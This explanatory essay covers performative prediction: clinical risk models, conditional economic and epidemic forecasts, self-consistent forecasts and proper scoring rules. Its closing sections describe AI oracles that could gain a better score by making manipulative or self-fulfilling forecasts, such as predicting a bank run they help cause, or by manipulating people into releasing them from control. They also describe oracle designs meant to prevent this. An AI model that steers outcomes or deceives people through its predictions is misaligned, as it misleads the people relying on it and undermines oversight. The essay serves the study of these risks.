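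Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of an action's effect less accurate. A British study of more than 17 million adults found that, after adjusting for other factors, smokers had a lower risk of death from covid-19. The researchers warned against reading this as an effect of smoking, but some policymakers initially did, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. The model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same lung disease leaves out the harm that smoking does by causing that disease.

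Restricting the data has the same weakness as including treatment, because patients who received a treatment often differ from those who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 were mainly meant to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model built from such data contains no information about how patients would do without ECMO.

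A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under current care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those ten years. Suppose a group's risk is 12 percent without statins and 8 percent with them, and half the group started taking them. The model would predict 10 percent. A doctor who prescribes statins only when the predicted risk is above 11 percent would leave these patients untreated, although their risk without statins is 12 percent.

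Van Geloven and colleagues argue convincingly that more computing power can't fix these problems. They don't measure how often doctors misread models in these ways or how many patients this harms. They mainly recommend that developers state which treatment decision a model is for and what treatment each predicted risk assumes, which takes little effort.

### Checking a forecast for an action nobody took

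We can observe only one potential outcome for each patient. If a doctor admits a woman and she survives, nobody can find out whether she would have survived at home. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) points out that the usual ways of measuring a model's performance therefore don't work for forecasts of the outcome under each action.

An auditor can compare the forecast for going home with what happened to patients who did go home, but those patients may not be typical. Suppose, contrary to the earlier assumption, that doctors considered how ill patients were. Of 100 patients without asthma, 50 are mild cases and 50 are severe. At home, 6 percent of mild cases and 18 percent of severe cases would die, so the correct forecast if everyone went home is 12 percent. Doctors send home 40 of the mild cases and 10 of the severe ones. On average, 8.4 percent of those 50 patients die, so the correct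 forecast looks 3.6 points too high.

The auditor can correct for this by weighting the patients who were sent home. Doctors sent home 80 percent of mild cases, so each mild patient sent home counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. They sent home 20 percent of severe cases, so each severe patient sent home counts as 5. The weighted death rate is 12 percent, which matches the forecast.

This check works only because the records include severity. If doctors had judged severity by eye without recording it, the auditor would have only the 8.4 percent figure and might wrongly change a sound forecast. The developer and the auditor usually rely on the same records, so a missing variable can lead both to the same error, and a bad model can then pass the check.

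Doctors using the model don't need every variable that was used to remove this bias. The method in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) lets a model predict from only some of them. For example, developers could use a slow laboratory test to compare patients fairly, then build a model that doesn't need the test at the bedside.

Randomised trials avoid the problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues note that developers can forecast the outcome of each action by purely predictive methods only if they use trial data. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

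A model that makes repeated forecasts can also count a treatment's benefit twice. If a patient starts blood pressure medication in January, her pressure is already lower in June, so a model that uses the June reading shouldn't also subtract the medication's full effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) compares several models for repeated visits. A simple model gave inconsistent risks over time for blood pressure treatment. Another fixed this without getting worse at ranking patients. A model that could handle several treatments was less well calibrated at first, but a two-part version reduced its average calibration error from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. The approach assumes that the developers already know which factors cause which, and good calibration doesn't prove that they do.

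The forecast for each action should also show its uncertainty, since doctors may have taken one action far more often than another, leaving less data on the rarer one. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) proposes giving a range of outcomes for each action and choosing the action with the best worst case. If the predicted recovery time is 6 to 10 days in hospital and 3 to 15 days at home, a doctor following this rule would choose hospital. The statistical guarantee covers the action chosen from the ranges, so the method accounts for how people will use the prediction.

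### Central-bank forecasts and epidemic scenarios

Some institutions already forecast the outcomes of specific actions. A central bank may publish an inflation forecast that assumes a particular path for interest rates, and epidemiologists may publish scenarios for different restrictions. People often read both as plain forecasts of what will happen.

Suppose a central bank's staff predict inflation of 4 percent if the bank leaves interest rates alone and 3 percent if it raises them. A company sees only the 4 percent and agrees to a pay rise of 4 percent. The bank then raises rates, inflation is 3 percent, and the company's wages rise faster than its prices. The staff were right, but the company made a process mistake by treating 4 percent as the inflation to expect whatever the bank did.

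An economist who compared the 4 percent with actual inflation would also wrongly record a one-point error. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that a conditional forecast is naturally biased when the policymaker departs from the assumed action. The fair comparison is with the forecast for the path the bank took. If it took a path nobody had considered, the staff would have to calculate a new forecast using only what they knew at the time.

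Conditional forecasts can also change the potential outcomes. If unions see the 4 percent forecast and demand higher wages, inflation may rise on every interest-rate path. Zezulka and Genin set aside such population-wide effects, but a central bank that expects a large public reaction would also need to allow for the effect of publishing its forecast.

Epidemic scenarios are even easier to misread. Suppose modellers predict 50,000 hospital admissions if a government does nothing and 20,000 if it closes schools and limits gatherings. The government imposes the restrictions, and hospitals admit 21,000 people. The relevant prediction was 20,000, which was only 1,000 too low, but a newspaper that compares the result with the 50,000 will call the modellers alarmist. The modellers can't claim the result confirms the 50,000, because nobody observed what would have happened without restrictions.

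"The government does nothing" is also a poorly defined action. Van Basshuysen notes that during the covid-19 pandemic, people began keeping their distance before government orders took effect. If this caution alone would have cut admissions to 35,000, the restrictions prevented about 15,000 admissions, not 30,000. Modellers therefore need to say whether a scenario assumes that people carry on as normal or respond to the danger, and possibly to the scenario itself.

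### Choosing predictions by their consequences

In 2021, van Basshuysen and colleagues argued that influencing outcomes is sometimes a legitimate purpose of a model. For example, a scenario could encourage people to protect themselves. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that it never is, because decision makers need models to weigh costs against benefits, and scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which outcome is best.

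Some machine-learning researchers have proposed, more generally, that if predictions shape outcomes, developers could choose the predictions that lead to the best results. The idea is appealing in the pneumonia case, where a forecast that asthma patients have a 25 percent risk of death would lead doctors to admit them, after which only 5 percent would die. The forecast would overstate the death rate by 20 points, but it would save lives.

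Zezulka and Genin reply that this doesn't require a false forecast. The 25 percent figure is correct if the forecaster presents it as the risk at home.

They also argue that steering people with predictions can backfire. In their invented example, caseworkers in Graz reserve training for people at moderate risk. Modellers who want to help unemployed women label more of them as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice the shift in scores and suspect the scores are too low, so they start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more likely to be men. The women end up worse off, and the caseworkers no longer trust the scores.

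Zezulka and Genin's main objection is that this approach hides value judgements inside the prediction. An employment service with one training place shows why this matters (the risks of long-term unemployment are invented):

| Worker | Risk without training | Risk with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Ben | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Carla | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

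A system designed to help the neediest would recommend Anna, and one designed to reduce unemployment as much as possible would recommend Carla. Caseworkers who saw only these recommendations would have no way to resolve the disagreement. If they saw the table, they might agree on Ben, who needs training almost as much as Anna and would benefit almost as much as Carla.

The same problem affects decision-focused learning, a method that trains a model to produce good decisions even if its predictions are inaccurate. If a hospital admits patients above a 10 percent risk, such a model might predict 90 percent for someone whose true risk is 12 percent. The admission decision is the same, but a doctor who later has to choose between two patients can't tell from these predictions which is in more danger.

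The objection is strongest when developers present a value judgement as a prediction. It is weaker when a system openly recommends an action and states its goal, and Zezulka and Genin accept that decision-focused learning is more honest in this respect. Per-action forecasts also depend on value judgements, because someone has to decide which actions to include and which outcomes matter. A table of unemployment risks, for example, leaves out wages and whether Ben wants to be trained. But people can see those choices and ask for another column to be added to the table.

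### Trials of deployment itself

A per-action forecast can be accurate and still achieve nothing if users ignore it or can't act on it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studies models that flag people for outreach when capacity is limited and not everyone complies, and shows that choosing a model by accuracy alone doesn't give the best results. Suppose a clinic can call only 50 patients. A call would help 30 of model A's top 50 patients but only 25 of model B's, so the clinic should use model A even though model B ranks the whole population better.

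A deployment trial tests the forecast together with the people who use it. The action being tested is giving a hospital the forecasts, and the trial randomly assigns which hospitals get them, as in the school trials described earlier. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend such a trial as the final test, even for models that forecast the outcome of each action. Van Amsterdam et al. prefer it to comparing outcomes before and after deployment.

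Trials have weaknesses too. As with the Wisconsin warning system, a finding of no effect is hard to interpret if nobody recorded what users did. Users' responses may also change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that address this problem. A job-training trial in a few towns may not reveal that trained workers are taking jobs from others.

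Researchers can sometimes test a rule on data from an old trial before paying for a new one, as van Geloven and colleagues suggest. Suppose a past trial had decided by coin toss whether to admit each of 400 pneumonia patients, half of them with asthma. To test the rule "admit only patients with asthma", researchers would look at the patients whose treatment matched the rule: about 100 with asthma in hospital and 100 without asthma at home. With the death rates used earlier, about 17 of these 200 patients would have died. Among the 200 or so whose treatment matched the opposite rule, about 33 would have died. Researchers couldn't learn from the old trial whether doctors would follow either rule, but they could rule out the worse one without putting more patients at risk.

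## Publishing a forecast that allows for its own effect

A forecast for each possible action is useful to the person who chooses the action. A company setting wages doesn't choose interest rates, so it mainly needs to know what inflation will be. For users like this, the forecaster can publish the inflation forecast that will be right once everyone, including the central bank, has responded to it.

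### Morgenstern's argument and the 1954 replies

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could publish an economic forecast that allowed for its own effect. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, many economists of the time hoped to forecast the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern objected that a forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome. He concluded that economic forecasts, unlike forecasts of natural events, necessarily invalidate themselves.

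A forecast that changes the outcome can still match the changed outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for prices, and Herbert Simon showed it for elections, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Both papers used the same theorem.

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the outcome it brings about. Let R(f) be the response function, which gives the average outcome after a forecast of f. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, like shares of a vote, and that R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A self-consistent forecast must then exist:

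1. Take the gap between outcome and forecast, R(f) - f.
2. At a forecast of 0, the gap can't be negative, because no outcome is below 0.
3. At a forecast of 1, the gap can't be positive, because no outcome is above 1.
4. The gap changes continuously as f goes from 0 to 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it must equal zero somewhere on the way, and at that point R(f) = f.

In the inflation example, where inflation would average 4 percent if the bank did nothing and the bank closes half the gap to its 2 percent target, the response function is

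R(f) = 4 - 0.5(f - 2) = 5 - 0.5f

Setting R(f) equal to f gives 1.5f = 5, so the self-consistent forecast is 3⅓ percent. The bank responds to the gap of 1⅓ points by lowering inflation by ⅔ of a point, and inflation averages 3⅓ percent, as forecast.

The proof needs the limits at 0 and 1. If a health department's inspectors always found as many violations as the department forecast, and customers reported another 10, the record would always be 10 above the forecast, so no forecast would be self-consistent. If the inspectors could find at most 50 violations, a forecast of 60 would be self-consistent, because they would find 50 and customers would report 10.

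### When no single forecast comes true

Continuity fails if people act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. For example, a motorway might have an 80 percent chance of congestion unless the forecast is above 50 percent, in which case many drivers take another route and the chance falls to 20 percent.

The outcome is therefore 0.8 for any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.2 for any forecast above it. A forecast of 0.8 is wrong because it drives people away and the outcome falls to 0.2, while a forecast of 0.2 leaves the outcome at 0.8. If the forecaster must publish one number, the best choices are 0.5, which is 30 points too low, and a number just above 0.5, which is about 30 points too high.

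Thresholds like this are common. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed figure. A forecaster can still give a separate forecast for each action, and a counsellor can use these forecasts because she chooses the action. They are less useful to a driver. He would learn that the chance of congestion is 80 percent if the other drivers stay on the motorway and 20 percent if they leave, but not whether they will stay or leave.

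### When several forecasts come true

Other response functions have more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share f of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and the share who then do so is 3f² - 2f³. The forecast will be correct if f is 0, 1/2 or 1.

| Forecast share | Share who withdraw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |
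| 1 | 1 |

Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all exactly right. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable, because a newspaper that started at 0.49 and kept replacing its forecast with the latest outcome would end up at 0, while one that started at 0.51 would end up at 1. The bank survives if the newspaper forecasts 0 and collapses if it forecasts 1, but the two forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose 0.

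Even more forecasts can come true when a shop stocks only as many loaves as it expects to sell. If 100 customers each want a loaf, any forecast from 0 to 100 will be correct. A manager who forecasts 40 loaves and orders that many will sell them all, so the forecast will be correct even though 60 customers go without.

### Knowing how people will respond

The 1954 proofs show that a self-consistent forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing the response function. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the price depends on what suppliers expect, which depends on how far they believe the forecast, so each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must therefore know every equation in the model and how credible the forecast will be, and may never find the right number.

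In the inflation example, the staff's forecast will be wrong if they misjudge how much the bank trusts it. If the bank only half trusts its staff and closes a quarter of the gap, the self-consistent forecast is 3.6 percent. If the staff expected full trust and published 3⅓ percent, inflation would average 3⅔ percent.

The forecaster also has to know how people will interpret the number. So far the bank has read each forecast as the inflation to expect if it does nothing. Suppose it learns that the 3⅓ already allows for its response, works back to the underlying 4 percent, and closes half of that 2-point gap. Inflation then averages 3 percent, so the staff should have published 3 instead of 3⅓. Switching to self-consistent forecasts can therefore change the response function that the staff used to calculate them.

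Kurt Rothschild found in 1964 that errors in a public forecast can have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's model of a farm market, in which the price swings up and down in cycles. Under certain conditions, a perfect public forecast makes the swings die away, and the price settles at its equilibrium. The price never settles there if the forecast is imperfect and people at least partly believe it.

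Palacio-Vera's own model gives more optimistic results for some situations. In it, people choose between two actions and revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If enough of the group are hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible.

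These results come from a simplified model, but the contrast is useful. A traffic forecaster can learn from mistakes because drivers' reactions move traffic in the opposite direction from the error. With a bank, the forecaster's credibility may decide the outcome, so a good record is weak evidence of insight.

### Minimising error after deployment

Machine-learning researchers have a more ambitious target than self-consistency. They call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error if people used it instead.

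At a stable point, by contrast, no other model would fit the current model's data better. To check for optimality, a data scientist has to compare models, each on the data it would produce. The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even in a simple case. With the split committee described earlier, the stable forecast was 3⅓ percent, while the optimal one was 3.2 percent and had a slightly smaller error.

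That difference is small and harmless, but others are not. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance, p, of a run on a bank. After readers have responded, the actual chance is

p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. To find the optimal one, we can count a run as 1 and no run as 0 and calculate the expected squared error of each forecast:

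| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The optimal forecast is that the bank will certainly suffer a run. Publishing it makes a run 95 percent likely, so it is 5 points too high, but it has the smallest expected error because it makes the outcome more predictable. The 10 percent forecast is exactly right and leaves the bank a 90 percent chance of avoiding a run.

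Separating learning from steering shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing a forecast of 10 percent and switches to 100. In current conditions, where nine banks in ten have no run, the switch raises the error from 0.090 to 0.9, so the learning component is a loss of 0.81. Publishing the new forecast then causes more runs, which lowers its error to 0.054, so steering more than offsets that loss. An auditor who saw only the fall from 0.090 to 0.054 would think that the AI had become better at predicting runs.

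Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that optimality is harder to check than stability, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform after deployment. Developers can try small changes to the model and keep those that reduce the error, but this finds only nearby improvements. If the newspaper started with a forecast of 10 percent, it would move down to about 3 percent and stop. Other methods explore more widely, but nobody can learn what happens after a forecast of 100 percent until someone publishes one.

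### What Perdomo proves about social prediction

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo gives a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 papers did. He proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that are calibrated after people respond to them. This holds even if the response function is unknown and has jumps, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. The forecaster can also calibrate the predictions within many chosen groups, such as older and younger patients.

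The method works by trial, and the final predictions are partly random:

1. Make predictions for a series of cases, choosing each one so that past misses at similar predictions roughly cancel out.
2. Keep the prediction rule used at each step.
3. For every new case, pick one of these rules at random and use its prediction.

The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases in the series, so quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves it. The error in ordinary machine learning shrinks at the same rate.

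Randomness solves the motorway problem in a limited sense. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 50 percent or 50.1 percent. The road is congested on 80 percent of the days with the first forecast and 20 percent of the days with the second, which makes 50 percent overall. An auditor who rounds both forecasts to 50 percent will find them perfectly calibrated. But on any given day the chance of congestion is either 80 or 20 percent, and a driver who reads "about 50 percent" cannot tell which. The theorem guarantees only that the forecasts will pass a chosen set of checks, and in this example those checks have to treat nearly equal forecasts alike.

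Perdomo himself shows that a forecast can be well calibrated but of little use. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to the middle than the forecast, so a forecast of 0 leads to a chance of 1 percent and a forecast of 100 percent leads to a chance of 99 percent. No single forecast matches the chance it produces. Randomly forecasting either 50 percent or very slightly more gives almost perfect calibration, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes because they are practically the same every time. A forecast of 0 understates the chance by one percentage point, but its expected squared error is only 0.01.

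Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which direction to steer them in. A forecast of 100 percent also has an error of 0.01, but if the event is a serious illness, the two forecasts have very different consequences for patients.

### Accurate forecasts of avoidable harm

Zezulka and Genin object to self-consistent forecasts for this reason. In the pneumonia case, if the forecaster predicts a low risk for asthma patients, doctors send them home and the risk turns out higher than predicted. If the forecaster predicts a high risk, doctors admit them and the risk turns out lower than predicted. To be accurate, the forecaster has to predict a risk somewhere in between, which leads doctors to give middling care.

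The death rates invented earlier, 5 percent in hospital and 25 percent at home, show how bad this could be. Suppose doctors admit no asthma patients when the predicted risk is 0, all of them when it is 25 percent, and a proportionate share in between. With f in percent, the death rate is

25 - 20 × (f / 25) = 25 - 0.8f

The self-consistent forecast is a 13.9 percent risk of death. Doctors then admit 56 of every 100 asthma patients, and about 14 of the 100 die, as forecast. If the doctors admitted all 100, 5 would die, so relying on the accurate forecast leads to about nine more deaths.

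Zezulka and Genin add that someone who aims only at self-consistency will correct self-defeating predictions but see nothing wrong with self-fulfilling ones, such as a high risk score that keeps an unemployed worker from getting a training place.

This objection is decisive when the user chooses the action, as doctors and caseworkers do, but weaker when the user can only adapt. The company setting wages needs the 3⅓ percent forecast, while the bank needs the forecast for each interest rate. A forecaster with both kinds of user can publish both kinds of forecast, clearly labelled, as long as the response function accounts for people seeing both.

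De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and reject the search for an equilibrium. They want institutions to keep monitoring what a model does and to judge it by whether it improves on their current practice. This test would catch the problem with the pneumonia forecast at once, if the hospital had recorded its earlier death rate. It can also help choose between several self-consistent forecasts, but a forecaster still needs another method to decide what number to publish.

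### AI predictors that gain from influence

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building "oracles", AI systems that answer questions and take no other action. People would presumably reward such a system for accurate predictions. As with the bank run, the AI could then get its best score by predicting a disaster that the prediction itself helps cause. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists this among the basic problems with oracles.

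Researchers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. Most work on these rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

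Without that assumption, honesty no longer gives the best score. If the actual chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, then

expected squared error = q(1 - q) + (q - p)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50 percent. The second measures how far the forecast is from the actual chance. Suppose the newspaper's AI lowers its forecast of a bank run from 10 to 9 percent, which lowers the actual chance to 9.6 percent. The forecast is now off by 0.6 percentage points, which adds only 0.00004 to the error, while the first term falls from 0.090 to 0.087. The AI can therefore reduce its total error by publishing a slightly false forecast.

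A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast is the only one that scores best when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule, there are response functions for which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about which response functions are likely, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it is completely certain. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent.

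Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out how far an expert would shift a forecast to get a better score in a simple case. An event has a 70 percent chance, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An honest forecast of 70 percent would be exactly right. But under squared error, Chan's formula gives 80 percent as the forecast with the best expected score, although publishing it raises the actual chance to only 72.5 percent.

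### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Chan proposes paying the expert the same fee whatever the outcome, and penalizing the expert if an audit finds that the forecast was dishonest. The expert then gains nothing by influencing the event and does best by reporting the true probability. But the auditors need an independent way to judge that probability, and if they had a good one, they would have less need for the expert. Chan also admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. And the remedy rewards reporting the probability as it stood before publication, so an honest forecast can still be wrong if publishing it changes the probability.

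Oesterheld and colleagues keep the link between pay and accuracy but change the formula. They first work out a limit on how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, it comes to

largest miss = slope of the response × distance of the forecast from 50 percent

In Chan's example, the slope is 0.25 and the forecast is 30 points from 50 percent, so the limit is 7.5 points, the exact distance between 80 and 72.5. Other scoring rules penalize misreporting more heavily relative to what the forecaster gains from a predictable event. If there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence the event, the designer can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as they like.

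Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can do this for events with more than two possible outcomes. A designer could use such a rule to ask whether a bank will fail, but not which of three candidates will win an election.

They also suggest training the AI in a way that gives it no credit for its influence. Repeated retraining does this, because each new forecast has to fit outcomes that have already happened. They show that this and several other methods, including prediction markets, lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts, but the designer cannot choose which one emerges. In the bank example, retraining could settle at either 10 or 90 percent, depending on where it started.

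### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the influence instead of correcting for it. They worry about a very capable AI that might choose its answers to manipulate people, perhaps into releasing it from human control. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks the AI a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
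2. The AI answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does this only rarely.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the AI's task ends with a score of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The AI's answer affects its score only when nobody reads the answer, so the AI can't improve its score by influencing readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden. For the central bank, that would be 4 percent.

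Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its error in the public cases never went away. For a company that would have made 6, it would correctly answer 6, and the company would then make

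0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about what will happen, but it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. An investor who takes the 6 as the profit to expect is still making a process mistake, even though the AI's designers avoided one.

The design has other drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in 100, the AI needs 50,000 questions to receive 500 scores, and some of the hidden answers may be urgent warnings. When an answer is hidden, people can't simply ask a second AI the same question, because the first AI could then be predicting a world in which they read the second AI's answer. The automatic system must also be able to find out the correct answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

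*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every real answer and no warnings are lost. However, the AI then depends on its model of what would happen if nobody read its answers. The paper also explains why forecasting what would happen if an answer went unread suits questions about risk, where people want to act on the forecast and prevent the predicted outcome.

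Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read every answer, and the AI's score depends on what happens next. The short list limits manipulation, but the outcome can still depend on the answer. If the AI names a share as the one that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. To know whether a question qualifies, people have to work out how they would respond to each answer.
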